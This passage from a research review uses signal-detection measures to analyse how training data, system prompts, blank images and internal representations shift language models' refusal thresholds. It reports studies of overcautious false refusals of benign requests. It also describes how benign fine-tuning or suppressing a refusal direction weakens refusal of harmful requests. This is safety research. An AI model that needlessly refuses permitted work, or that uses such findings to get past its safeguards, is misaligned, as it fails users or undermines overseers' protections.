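| Trigger-matched | 97% | 56% | 1.73 | −1.02 | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| **Qwen2.5**, before training | 22% | 6% | 0.78 | +1.16 | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Alpaca | 100% | 90% | 1.30* | −1.93* | 43.3% | 30.4% |
| Trigger-matched | 99% | 75% | 1.65 | −1.50 | 15.0% | 0.0% |

*With the log-linear correction for a hit rate of 100% in 100 trials.

Compared with Alpaca, the matched examples raised the threshold for both models. They may also have improved discrimination, but d' is imprecise with hit rates this high and only 100 harmful prompts. On all five benign test sets, false refusals in these supervised runs stayed well above their level before training, except that Qwen2.5 had none on GSM8K. The paper, however, describes false refusals as falling below that level.

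Surprisingly, a model trained on 22,000 helpful answers refused almost every school mathematics problem. The training loss weighted refusals and helpful examples separately, so the refusals may have had far more influence than their number alone would give them. The paper attributes the large improvements on mathematics and database questions to technical words such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous only out of context. That explanation could apply to database queries but hardly to school mathematics.

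Alpaca and the matched set differ in size, style and subject, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the triggers. Another experiment comes closer to isolating it by building the benign training set from the rephrased triggers instead. False refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with the original triggers to 54.6% with one detail dropped and 60.3% with several dropped, about as high as with Alpaca. Harmful replies on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Benign examples had to share most of the harmful requests' content to prevent false refusals, but examples that did so also slightly weakened the refusal of harmful requests. The study identified refusals with a phrase search, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

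### Finding the words that matter

Liu and colleagues looked for individual words that act as refusal cues by masking each token in a harmful request and measuring how much the log-probability of the model's refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote a benign request around the most influential tokens, and another model answered it. This produced 627 benign examples to accompany 1,000 harmful ones.

A 7B reasoning model was fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, or on harmful examples plus benign requests built from either randomly chosen or influential words. In the table, H is the average share of safe replies on three sets of harmful prompts, and F is the average false refusal rate on samples from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject.

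| Benign examples | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 48.7% | 1.33 | −0.63 |
| Built from random words | 80.2% | 35.3% | 1.23 | −0.24 |
| Built from influential words | 85.9% | 28.0% | 1.66 | −0.25 |

Both kinds of benign example raised the threshold by the same amount, but only the examples with influential words improved discrimination. The phrase-ratio argument predicts this if the method finds the words the model relies on too heavily. The two kinds differ in F by about 22 prompts out of 300, so chance could explain part of the difference. H and F also come from different scoring rules, so the individual values are rough.

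Adding such benign requests to the reinforcement learning prompts cut the average false refusal rate from 74.3% to 28.7%, while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%.

### Stock refusals in the replies

Refusals in safety datasets are often more uniform than the requests. In a sample of 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, 222 replies opened with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* tests the stock statement and the reasons separately. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 safety examples, so safety examples made up 20% of the data in every run. Only the replies to the harmful requests changed between runs.

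The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after each version of the training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain openly harmful requests, and the other two sets contain borderline benign ones.

| Replies to harmful training requests | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
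| Reasons, then statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons only, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reasons only, request-specific | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the opening statement, which left only the reasons, raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%. Naming the requested act in the reasons, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behavior is illegal", raised it to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by only two to four percentage points, except that reasons-only training left the AdvBench rate unchanged. On four other safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, average harmful compliance was 20% with reasons only and 21% with a statement followed by reasons.

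Reply length doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers cut the reasons to their first sentence, making the replies about as long as the bare statements, the model complied with 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

The refusal wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety reply, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but in this dataset it marked the safety examples. Any fixed opening could have this effect, because predicting one is nearly the same problem as choosing a class label. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original wording raised compliance from 39% to 55% for Llama, but did not improve it on XSTest for Gemma-2-9B.

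Llama's first-token predictions fit this explanation. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token. On AdvBench, the entropy of these predictions averaged 0.04 after training on statements with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone.

A further experiment paired stock replies with particular words in the request. The researchers chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful requests. Each version was assigned a different word. The roughly 51 replies to requests containing that word included a refusal statement, while the rest gave only reasons. The researchers then tested every version on 50 benign requests per word. For every word and all four models, the version with refusal statements paired with that word complied least often or tied for least. For example, Llama answered 72% of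 the benign "shoot" requests when the statements were paired with "shoot", and 88% to 90% when they were paired with another word. The share of harmful requests containing each word was the same in every version, so the class ratio alone can't explain the difference.

### The same mix with different replies

The researchers also increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 and kept the rest of the set-up unchanged, which implies that every run used 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts.

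| Safety examples | Share of the data | Statement only | Statement, then reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With bare statements, the model's refusal threshold fell about as much as the base-rate formula predicts. The prior odds of refusal rose eightfold, which should lower the threshold by 1.1 standard deviations at a d' of about 1.8. The rise in false refusals corresponds to a drop of 0.9. With reasons alone, the same change in the mix had almost no effect.

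The flat result for reasons alone did not hold for every model. With that format, the increase in safety data lowered compliance on XSTest and OKTest together by 10 points for Mistral-7B, nine for Gemma-2-9B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. With bare refusal statements, it fell by 12, 15 and 23 points, respectively, and by 28 for Llama. The effect of the mix therefore depends on the reply format, but it can persist even when the replies contain no refusal statement.

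The usual format of a statement followed by reasons also showed little change, although it produced many false refusals at every size. This seems to conflict with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that more such examples caused more false refusals. But safety examples made up at most 9.1% of their data, less than half the smallest share tested here, so most of the effect may occur before the share reaches 20%. In both studies, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together.

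### Models and judges

The main experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters, but the result also held for larger ones. With 256 safety examples, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 75% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on reasons alone and 50% after training on statements with reasons. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 79% and 42%. All these models started without safety training, so the experiments don't show how much the reply format matters for a model already trained to refuse.

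The scoring is a larger concern. The study's judge, Llama-3.3-70B, counted replies that gave reasons for not helping as refusals, even if they never stated a refusal. This makes sense, because such replies still withhold what the user asked for. But the judge's instructions differed for harmful and benign requests. Any attempt to provide the information counted as compliance on a harmful request, even after a disclaimer, while any disclaimer or ethical caution counted as a refusal on a benign one, even if a full answer followed.

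The stricter rule may exaggerate the benefit of removing refusal statements. In one example, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football, and the reply apologises for the model's lack of physical abilities before giving useful tips, which the judge would count as a refusal. Models trained on stock apologies probably write more replies like this, so some of their apparent false refusals may be answers with an unnecessary apology. For the reasons-only version of Llama, compliance on XSTest was 71% under the strict rule, 81% under the lenient one and 74% according to human readers. The human check covered only that version, so it can't show how accurately the judge scored models trained with refusal statements.

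On harmful requests, an apology might mislead a judge into rating a reply as safer than it is. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of replies that were identical except that one opened with an apology. Nine of the judges, including Llama 3 70B, tended to rate the apologetic version as safer. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a possible source of such a bias in the training data for one safety classifier, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful".

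If Llama-3.3-70B has the same bias, it may have missed some harmful replies from the models trained with statements, which would exaggerate how much removing the statements reduces safety. When GPT-5.1 rescored the replies, the reasons-only version of Llama complied with 2% of MaliciousInstruct's requests instead of 6%, and the version with statements and reasons complied with none. Compliance on XSTest hardly changed, at 70% for the reasons-only version and 38% for the version with both, so the main result doesn't depend on using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge.

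## System prompts and blank images that move the threshold

A refusal cue can also lie outside the request. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message, and many now accept images too. If this context contains no information about whether a request is harmful, it should affect c more than d', although an instruction to examine the user's intent carefully could still improve discrimination. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this by changing the context while keeping the requests the same.

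### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family gives the model a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe partial help, or processing a text without following it. Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity. In the refusing family, a vague prompt reads "Be safety-first when responding", an explicit one states what to refuse, and the third kind adds what to do in unclear cases. The researchers tested ten open-weight models under every prompt on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest, and three frontier models on a much smaller set.

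The researchers computed d' and c for each combination of model, family and clarity. They then calculated each factor's partial η², which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Partial η² for d' | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

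Models differed widely in both measures, while the system prompt mainly affected the threshold. Average c was 0.55 with prompts that prioritise answering and 0.30 with prompts that prioritise refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.36, about the average, this shift would raise the hit rate from 73% to 81% and the false refusal rate from 4% to 7%. According to the offset formula, raising the harmful share of the training mix from 50% to 64% would produce the same shift. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on harmful jailbreaks alone lowered c by much more, between 1.1 and 2.0.

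Prompt family also had a small effect on d', which averaged 2.46 with answering prompts and 2.25 with evidence prompts. Because c is half of a sum, its change of 0.25 means that z(H) + z(F) moved by 0.50, more than twice the 0.21 change in d', which is z(H) − z(F). The direction of the difference in d' also varied from model to model.

Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The drop in c may be due partly to the clearer prompts mentioning refusal as an option, rather than to clarity itself. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", but in seven of the eight families, including the one that prioritises answering, at least one fallback prompt specifies when to refuse.

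The evidence on the three frontier models is weak because each received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's d' of 4.08, the highest in the study, is not very reliable. The main pattern holds without these models. Among the ten models with full data, prompt family had a smaller effect on d' (partial η² = 0.063) than on c (partial η² = 0.360).

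More generally, labelling errors could look like a small threshold shift. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the replies and agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 replies from the frontier models. Most disagreements were about what counts as safe partial help, and the judge called six of 27 such replies refusals. System prompts change how often models offer this kind of help, so the judge's errors could vary with the prompt. The study's ROC curves were calculated from each model's average d' rather than measured, so they can't show whether the equal-spread formula fits.

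### A picture with nothing in it

The Gemma-3-12B result near the start of this report comes from a larger experiment by Zhang and colleagues on 17 open vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. In each setting, they tested 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench, both with and without a plain white picture. None of the requests mentioned a picture.

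The picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Zhang and colleagues report each shift as the fall in c, so a positive number means more refusals. The shifts ranged from −0.95 to +0.76. In 14 settings the picture clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of replies, and every shift that was clear under both judges had the same direction under both.

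The table shows seven of the settings, with and without the picture.

| Setting | F, text only | F, with picture | H, text only | H, with picture | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% | 1.53 → 1.19 | −0.52 → −1.25 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 2.12 → 1.98 | +0.51 → −0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% | 0.96 → 1.10 | −0.65 → −1.13 |
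| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% | 1.76 → 1.01 | +0.92 → +1.21 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 43.6% | 20.2% | 93.9% | 69.6% | 1.70 → 1.34 | −0.69 → +0.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% | 1.11 → 1.12 | +0.25 → +1.10 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% | 3.0% | 90.7% | 71.0% | 2.06 → 2.42 | −0.29 → +0.66 |

Qwen3-VL-2B had the largest rise in false refusals, at 34 points, while its refusals of harmful requests rose by only about seven.

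Discriminability clearly changed in half of the settings, falling in eight and rising in three. Unequal spreads could produce some of these changes. As in the jailbreak experiments, a line relating z(H) to z(F) with a slope below 1 would make the computed d' fall as a model becomes stricter and rise as it becomes looser. Two models fit this pattern: Qwen3-VL-2B, whose two points give a slope of 0.63, and MiMo-VL with reasoning turned on.

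A pure threshold shift doesn't explain Pixtral-12B's results. The blank picture halved its refusals of harmful requests but left its refusals of harmless ones almost unchanged, so its refusals separated the two less well. MiMo-VL with reasoning off also became looser while its d' fell, which a threshold shift alone could explain only if the slope were about 1.5. A blank picture mostly moves the threshold, but in some models it probably affects discrimination too.

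### Photographs, filler text and position

The shift doesn't depend on the picture being blank. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the white picture with an ordinary photograph, the new shifts correlated with the original ones at 0.97 across the 22 settings. With 20 different photographs spread over the requests, the correlation was 0.93. In the 15 settings that had a clear shift and complete results for this test, changing the size and number of blank pictures never reversed the direction of the shift.

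Adding a picture also makes the input longer, so the researchers tested neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. The filler had a much smaller effect than the picture in nine of the 15 settings, and it moved the threshold in the opposite direction from the picture in two. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the picture or further. One of these was Gemma-3-12B, where filler shifted the threshold by +0.85 and the picture shifted it by +0.65 in the same run. This result shows that irrelevant context can move a threshold, but not that a picture has any special effect on that model.

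The threshold moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the picture came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the picture couldn't have changed how they represented the request in those settings. In another test, the researchers stopped all later positions from reading the picture. This removed some or all of the shift in four of the five models, and the result for the fifth was unclear.

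### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Their measurements mostly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who nevertheless call this conclusion incorrect.

Without a picture, the ten models refused 79% to nearly 100% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the safe ones. No blank picture had an effect as large as that difference, so the text matters most. However, these requests are a poor test for a threshold shift. Five of the models already refused more than 94% of the harmful requests, which left little room for an increase, and the safe requests came from a collection of ordinary instructions, most of which are probably far from the threshold.

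A similar shift appeared where refusal rates had room to rise. Adding a blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6%, an increase of 0.64 in z(H). Zhang and colleagues found an increase of 0.57 for the same model. Li and colleagues suggest that pictures activate a stricter safety mode in this model.

### Two checkpoints with different training data

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. One clue is that the two LLaVA-1.5 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) moved in opposite directions, by −0.85 and +0.48, even though they share an architecture and most of their training data.

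LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into input tokens for Vicuna, a text-only chat model that had already learned to refuse some requests. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the combined model on 665,000 examples in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Most were ordinary questions about pictures, such as what colour a man's shirt is, and some were text conversations.

The checkpoints come from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. A safety classifier had flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's data as harmful. For the Clean version, they removed harmful examples and retrained the model. For the Mixed version, they kept the original data and added their own safety dataset, VLGuard, which has about 2,000 refusals and 1,000 helpful answers, all with pictures. The refusals made up about 0.3% of the Mixed version's fine-tuning data.

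On the same requests, c was lower for Mixed than for Clean by 0.90 without a picture and by 2.23 with a blank picture. These refusals probably lowered the threshold for text-only requests too, but by much less than for requests with a picture.

In the Clean version's data, pictures accompanied ordinary questions and helpful answers, while many of the refusals it still gave probably came from Vicuna's text-only training. The model could therefore have learned to treat a picture as a cue to answer. The Mixed version could have learned to refuse risky-looking requests that came with a picture, because most such requests in its data were probably VLGuard examples paired with refusals. Pictures were also common in its benign examples, so counting pictures alone would predict almost no shift, but a benign question about a shirt looks nothing like a risky request.

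Another experiment supports the idea that the two contexts can have partly separate thresholds. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the text-only refusals from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, together with 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary examples. The share of harmful text requests that the model answered fell from 6.5% to zero, but the refusals hardly carried over to requests with pictures. When a harmful written instruction came with a harmless picture, the model still answered 85.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% before. Refusals learned with pictures did carry over to plain text. After training on VLGuard instead, the model answered none of the text-only requests and 0.9% of those with pictures.

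Training data are therefore a plausible explanation for the LLaVA result, but the evidence comes from only one pair of checkpoints, whose data differed in two ways. A better test would train copies of one model on the same refusals and change only which examples include a picture.

The explanation is also incomplete, because the presence of pictures alone can't account for InternVL3.5-8B becoming stricter with reasoning on (+0.15) and looser with it off (−0.26). Both settings use the same weights, but training may have taught the model to respond differently in the two modes.

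### White images after safety tuning

VLGuard can also lower the threshold of a model that has already finished its main training. Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone and found that it refused all of XSTest's unsafe prompts but also 58.4% of the safe ones. Adding 5,000 ordinary image examples cut refusals to 19.2% of safe prompts and 94.0% of unsafe ones. Adding 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples instead cut them to 18.9% and 91.5%. Either addition raised c from about −1.5 to about −0.3. XSTest contains only text, so these figures don't show whether text-only benign examples reduce false refusals of requests that include an image.

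Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, tuned two newer models on VLGuard, with benign examples making up a third of the data. They then tested the models on safe instructions from MSSBench, a benchmark in which the accompanying picture determines whether a request is safe, and presented each instruction in three ways.

| Model after VLGuard tuning | Refused, text only | Refused, related picture | Refused, white picture |
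|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.6% | 32.6% | 42.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.0% | 42.5% | 48.7% |

A white picture made both models refuse more often, as it did with the Mixed version of LLaVA. This comparison used only harmless instructions, so it can't separate a change in c from one in d'. It also has no white-picture results from before tuning. But with a related picture attached, the models handled more than 99% of the harmless instructions correctly before tuning, so tuning must have produced most of the false refusals seen with related pictures.

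Ding and colleagues attribute the problem to VLGuard's stock replies, which mostly begin with "I'm sorry". To test this, they kept the harmful requests and had another model write new replies that explained the danger before responding safely. They compared both versions on MSSBench's safe and unsafe situations. In the table, H is the share of unsafe situations in which the model gave a suitable warning or other safe response, and F is the share of safe situations in which it failed to give a suitable answer. H and F differ slightly from refusal rates, but d' and c are calculated the same way.

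| Model and tuning | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, before | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.78 | +2.04 |
| VLGuard, original replies | 62.1% | 35.6% | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| VLGuard, explanatory replies | 23.0% | 8.8% | 0.61 | +1.05 |
| **InternVL2.5-8B**, before | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.84 | +2.30 |
| VLGuard, original replies | 60.3% | 36.7% | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| VLGuard, explanatory replies | 35.4% | 11.7% | 0.82 | +0.78 |

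The original replies lowered c by about two standard deviations, and the explanatory ones by one to one and a half. Neither clearly improved d'. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that the models tuned on the original replies caught more unsafe situations because they rejected more pictures of every kind. Both versions used the same harmful requests in the same proportion, so the difference in c must come from the replies rather than the class mix.

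## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse inside the model

So far, d' and c have described only behaviour. If a model recognises harm and decides whether to refuse in separate internal steps, changing the training mix might alter the decision without affecting recognition. Researchers have found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal inside open models, though these don't correspond neatly to d' and c.

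### One direction for refusal

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these states. It computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, and labels the request harmful if the sum is above zero. Researchers fit w and b to requests with known labels and then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information that a linear classifier can use to separate harmful requests from benign ones. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, and the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies harm, such as the style of a dataset.

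Chat software wraps each request in a template of fixed marker tokens, the last few of which separate the request from the model's reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average hidden states at these closing tokens for harmful and harmless requests. In all 13 chat models they studied, the difference gave a single direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction strengthened, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

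These models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the averages alone can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Later work suggests that much of it concerns refusal in general. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals of questions a model can't answer, such as those about fictional people. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical), and they became more specialised in the upper layers. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that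 found several within a cone.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the model's hidden state at the last token of the request with its hidden state at the last token of the template, just before the reply. To find out what each state represents, they looked at harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the answered harmful requests tended to lie closer to other harmful requests, and the refused harmless ones closer to other harmless requests. At the end of the template, the answered harmful requests tended to lie closer to other requests that the model had answered, and the refused harmless ones closer to others that it had refused.

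Each position gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them is only around 0.1. Strengthening either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". But in an example where a user wants to make a bomb, strengthening the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to favour words that refuse, whatever the question. When a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work at this shallower level of word choice.

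They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. This may help explain why training Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, as described earlier, also made it refuse many unrelated requests. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The model's hidden states can therefore contain evidence of harm even when it doesn't refuse. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions and proposes a training method that ties them together.

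In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied which tokens chat models rely on when deciding whether to refuse. In six models, attention from the last position before the reply went more to the template tokens and less to the request when the request was harmful. They then replaced some of the internal states for a harmful request with those for a harmless one and used a probe to estimate whether the model would comply. Replacing the states at the template tokens had a large effect on this estimate, while replacing those at the request's tokens had little.

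The template is the same for every request, so any information about harm at its tokens must have come from the request. The models apparently base refusal on a summary formed after processing the request. This fits the finding that a blank picture can move the threshold even when it comes after the request.

Signal detection theory has one score and a threshold, whereas these models appear to compute a second score, the refusal signal, from a first, the harmfulness signal. If so, the harmfulness signal is not equivalent to d', nor the refusal signal to c. Losing information between the two signals also lowers behavioural d', so a model could refuse almost at random even if its harmfulness signal perfectly separated harmful from benign requests at the end of the request.

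### Training on benign data alone

Earlier experiments changed the share of refusals in the training mix. Cao and colleagues took this to the extreme by fine-tuning finished chat models on ordinary benign data with almost no refusals. They used eight models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and five public datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Dolly (general instructions, like Alpaca), Code-Alpaca (programming requests) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. They made another 18 by training all the weights of two of the models on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca.

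Two judge models labelled the replies to 288 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage that the main judge labelled as compliance, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
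| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 1 | 79 | 69 | 79 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3 | 47 | 47 | 62 | – | – |

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models. Alpaca had the most consistent effect, weakening refusal in all 24 of its LoRA runs. Code-Alpaca produced the highest harmful compliance rate in a LoRA run, 91.7% for one version of Ministral-8B. Runs that differed only in random seed had compliance rates up to 26 points apart.

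By the base-rate argument, a mix without refusals should raise the threshold. But two of the five datasets usually had no effect, and class proportions can't explain the difference because all five have practically the same share of refusals. One plausible reason is that training mostly affects requests that resemble the training examples, and harmful test requests look more like general instructions than mathematics problems. That can't be the whole explanation, since training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K greatly weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B.

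### What the probes found

Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the information can still be read in the same way after fine-tuning, whereas a newly fitted probe could show only that it was still present somewhere.

At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. A randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, and accuracy at the original cut-off was at least 97.7%. These results include the version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

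At the end of the template, the probes still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but the two groups had moved closer together. In the models with weakened refusal, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The next table shows how much of the original separation remained, measured as the d' of the probe's scores, where 1 means no change.

| Probe or test set | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
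|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, main test set | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe, XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Original probe, other new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is a control, a probe for the length of the request. It also did worse at the end of the template, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. But the harmfulness reading followed refusal much more closely. In every model, each version with weakened refusal had less separation left than any version that kept its refusal behaviour. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the remaining separation and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

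The same pattern held for individual requests. On the scale used here, the original model's average score is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median score of 0.95 at the end of the request but 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 there for those it still refused. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, most of the change in the end-of-template score came within the first eighth of training, before most of the rise in compliance.

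The near-perfect scores at the end of the request partly reflect the choice of test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could learn to tell the collections apart. Matching requests by length didn't change the result. But on requests from new sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, and some separation was lost at the end of the request too.

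### Did only the threshold move?

Cao and colleagues conclude that the models with weakened refusal still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally but refused less. This doesn't establish that the refusal threshold (c) moved while behavioural sensitivity (d') stayed the same. Calculating either requires a false refusal rate, which the study lacks because the judges labelled only replies to harmful requests.

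The missing refusal rates on benign requests could completely change the interpretation. If every reply that didn't comply counts as a refusal, Llama-3.1-8B's hit rate fell from about 99% to an average of 53% after training on Alpaca. Suppose it had previously refused 20% of borderline benign requests. If only the threshold moved, c rose by about 2.4 and the model would now refuse fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If it still refused 20%, d' fell from 3.3 to 0.9.

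Some of the internal evidence also counts against a simple threshold shift. Raising a threshold should let through the harmful requests with the lowest probe scores in the original model. But that model's scores at the end of the template hardly predicted which requests would get through, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random pair correctly) of 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. Fine-tuning also lowered the scores of harmful requests but not those of harmless ones, whereas an equal offset would have lowered both. This looks more like a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing, which could also reduce behavioural d'. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Cao and colleagues fitted the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, not to rank harmful requests by how readily the model refuses them.

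In the original models, the probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of the borderline benign requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of the benign ones. Taking the middle of each range gives a d' of about 1.7 and a c of about −1.2 at the end of the template, and a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about +1.0 at the end of the request. The two probes therefore differ much more in threshold than in discrimination on these requests. Neither separates harmful from benign requests nearly as well here as on the main test set, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmful and borderline requests similarly.

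Even before any fine-tuning, Ministral-8B complied with 24% of harmful requests, although a probe could identify such requests almost perfectly. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, so the change at the end of the template may cause the weaker refusals or only accompany them.

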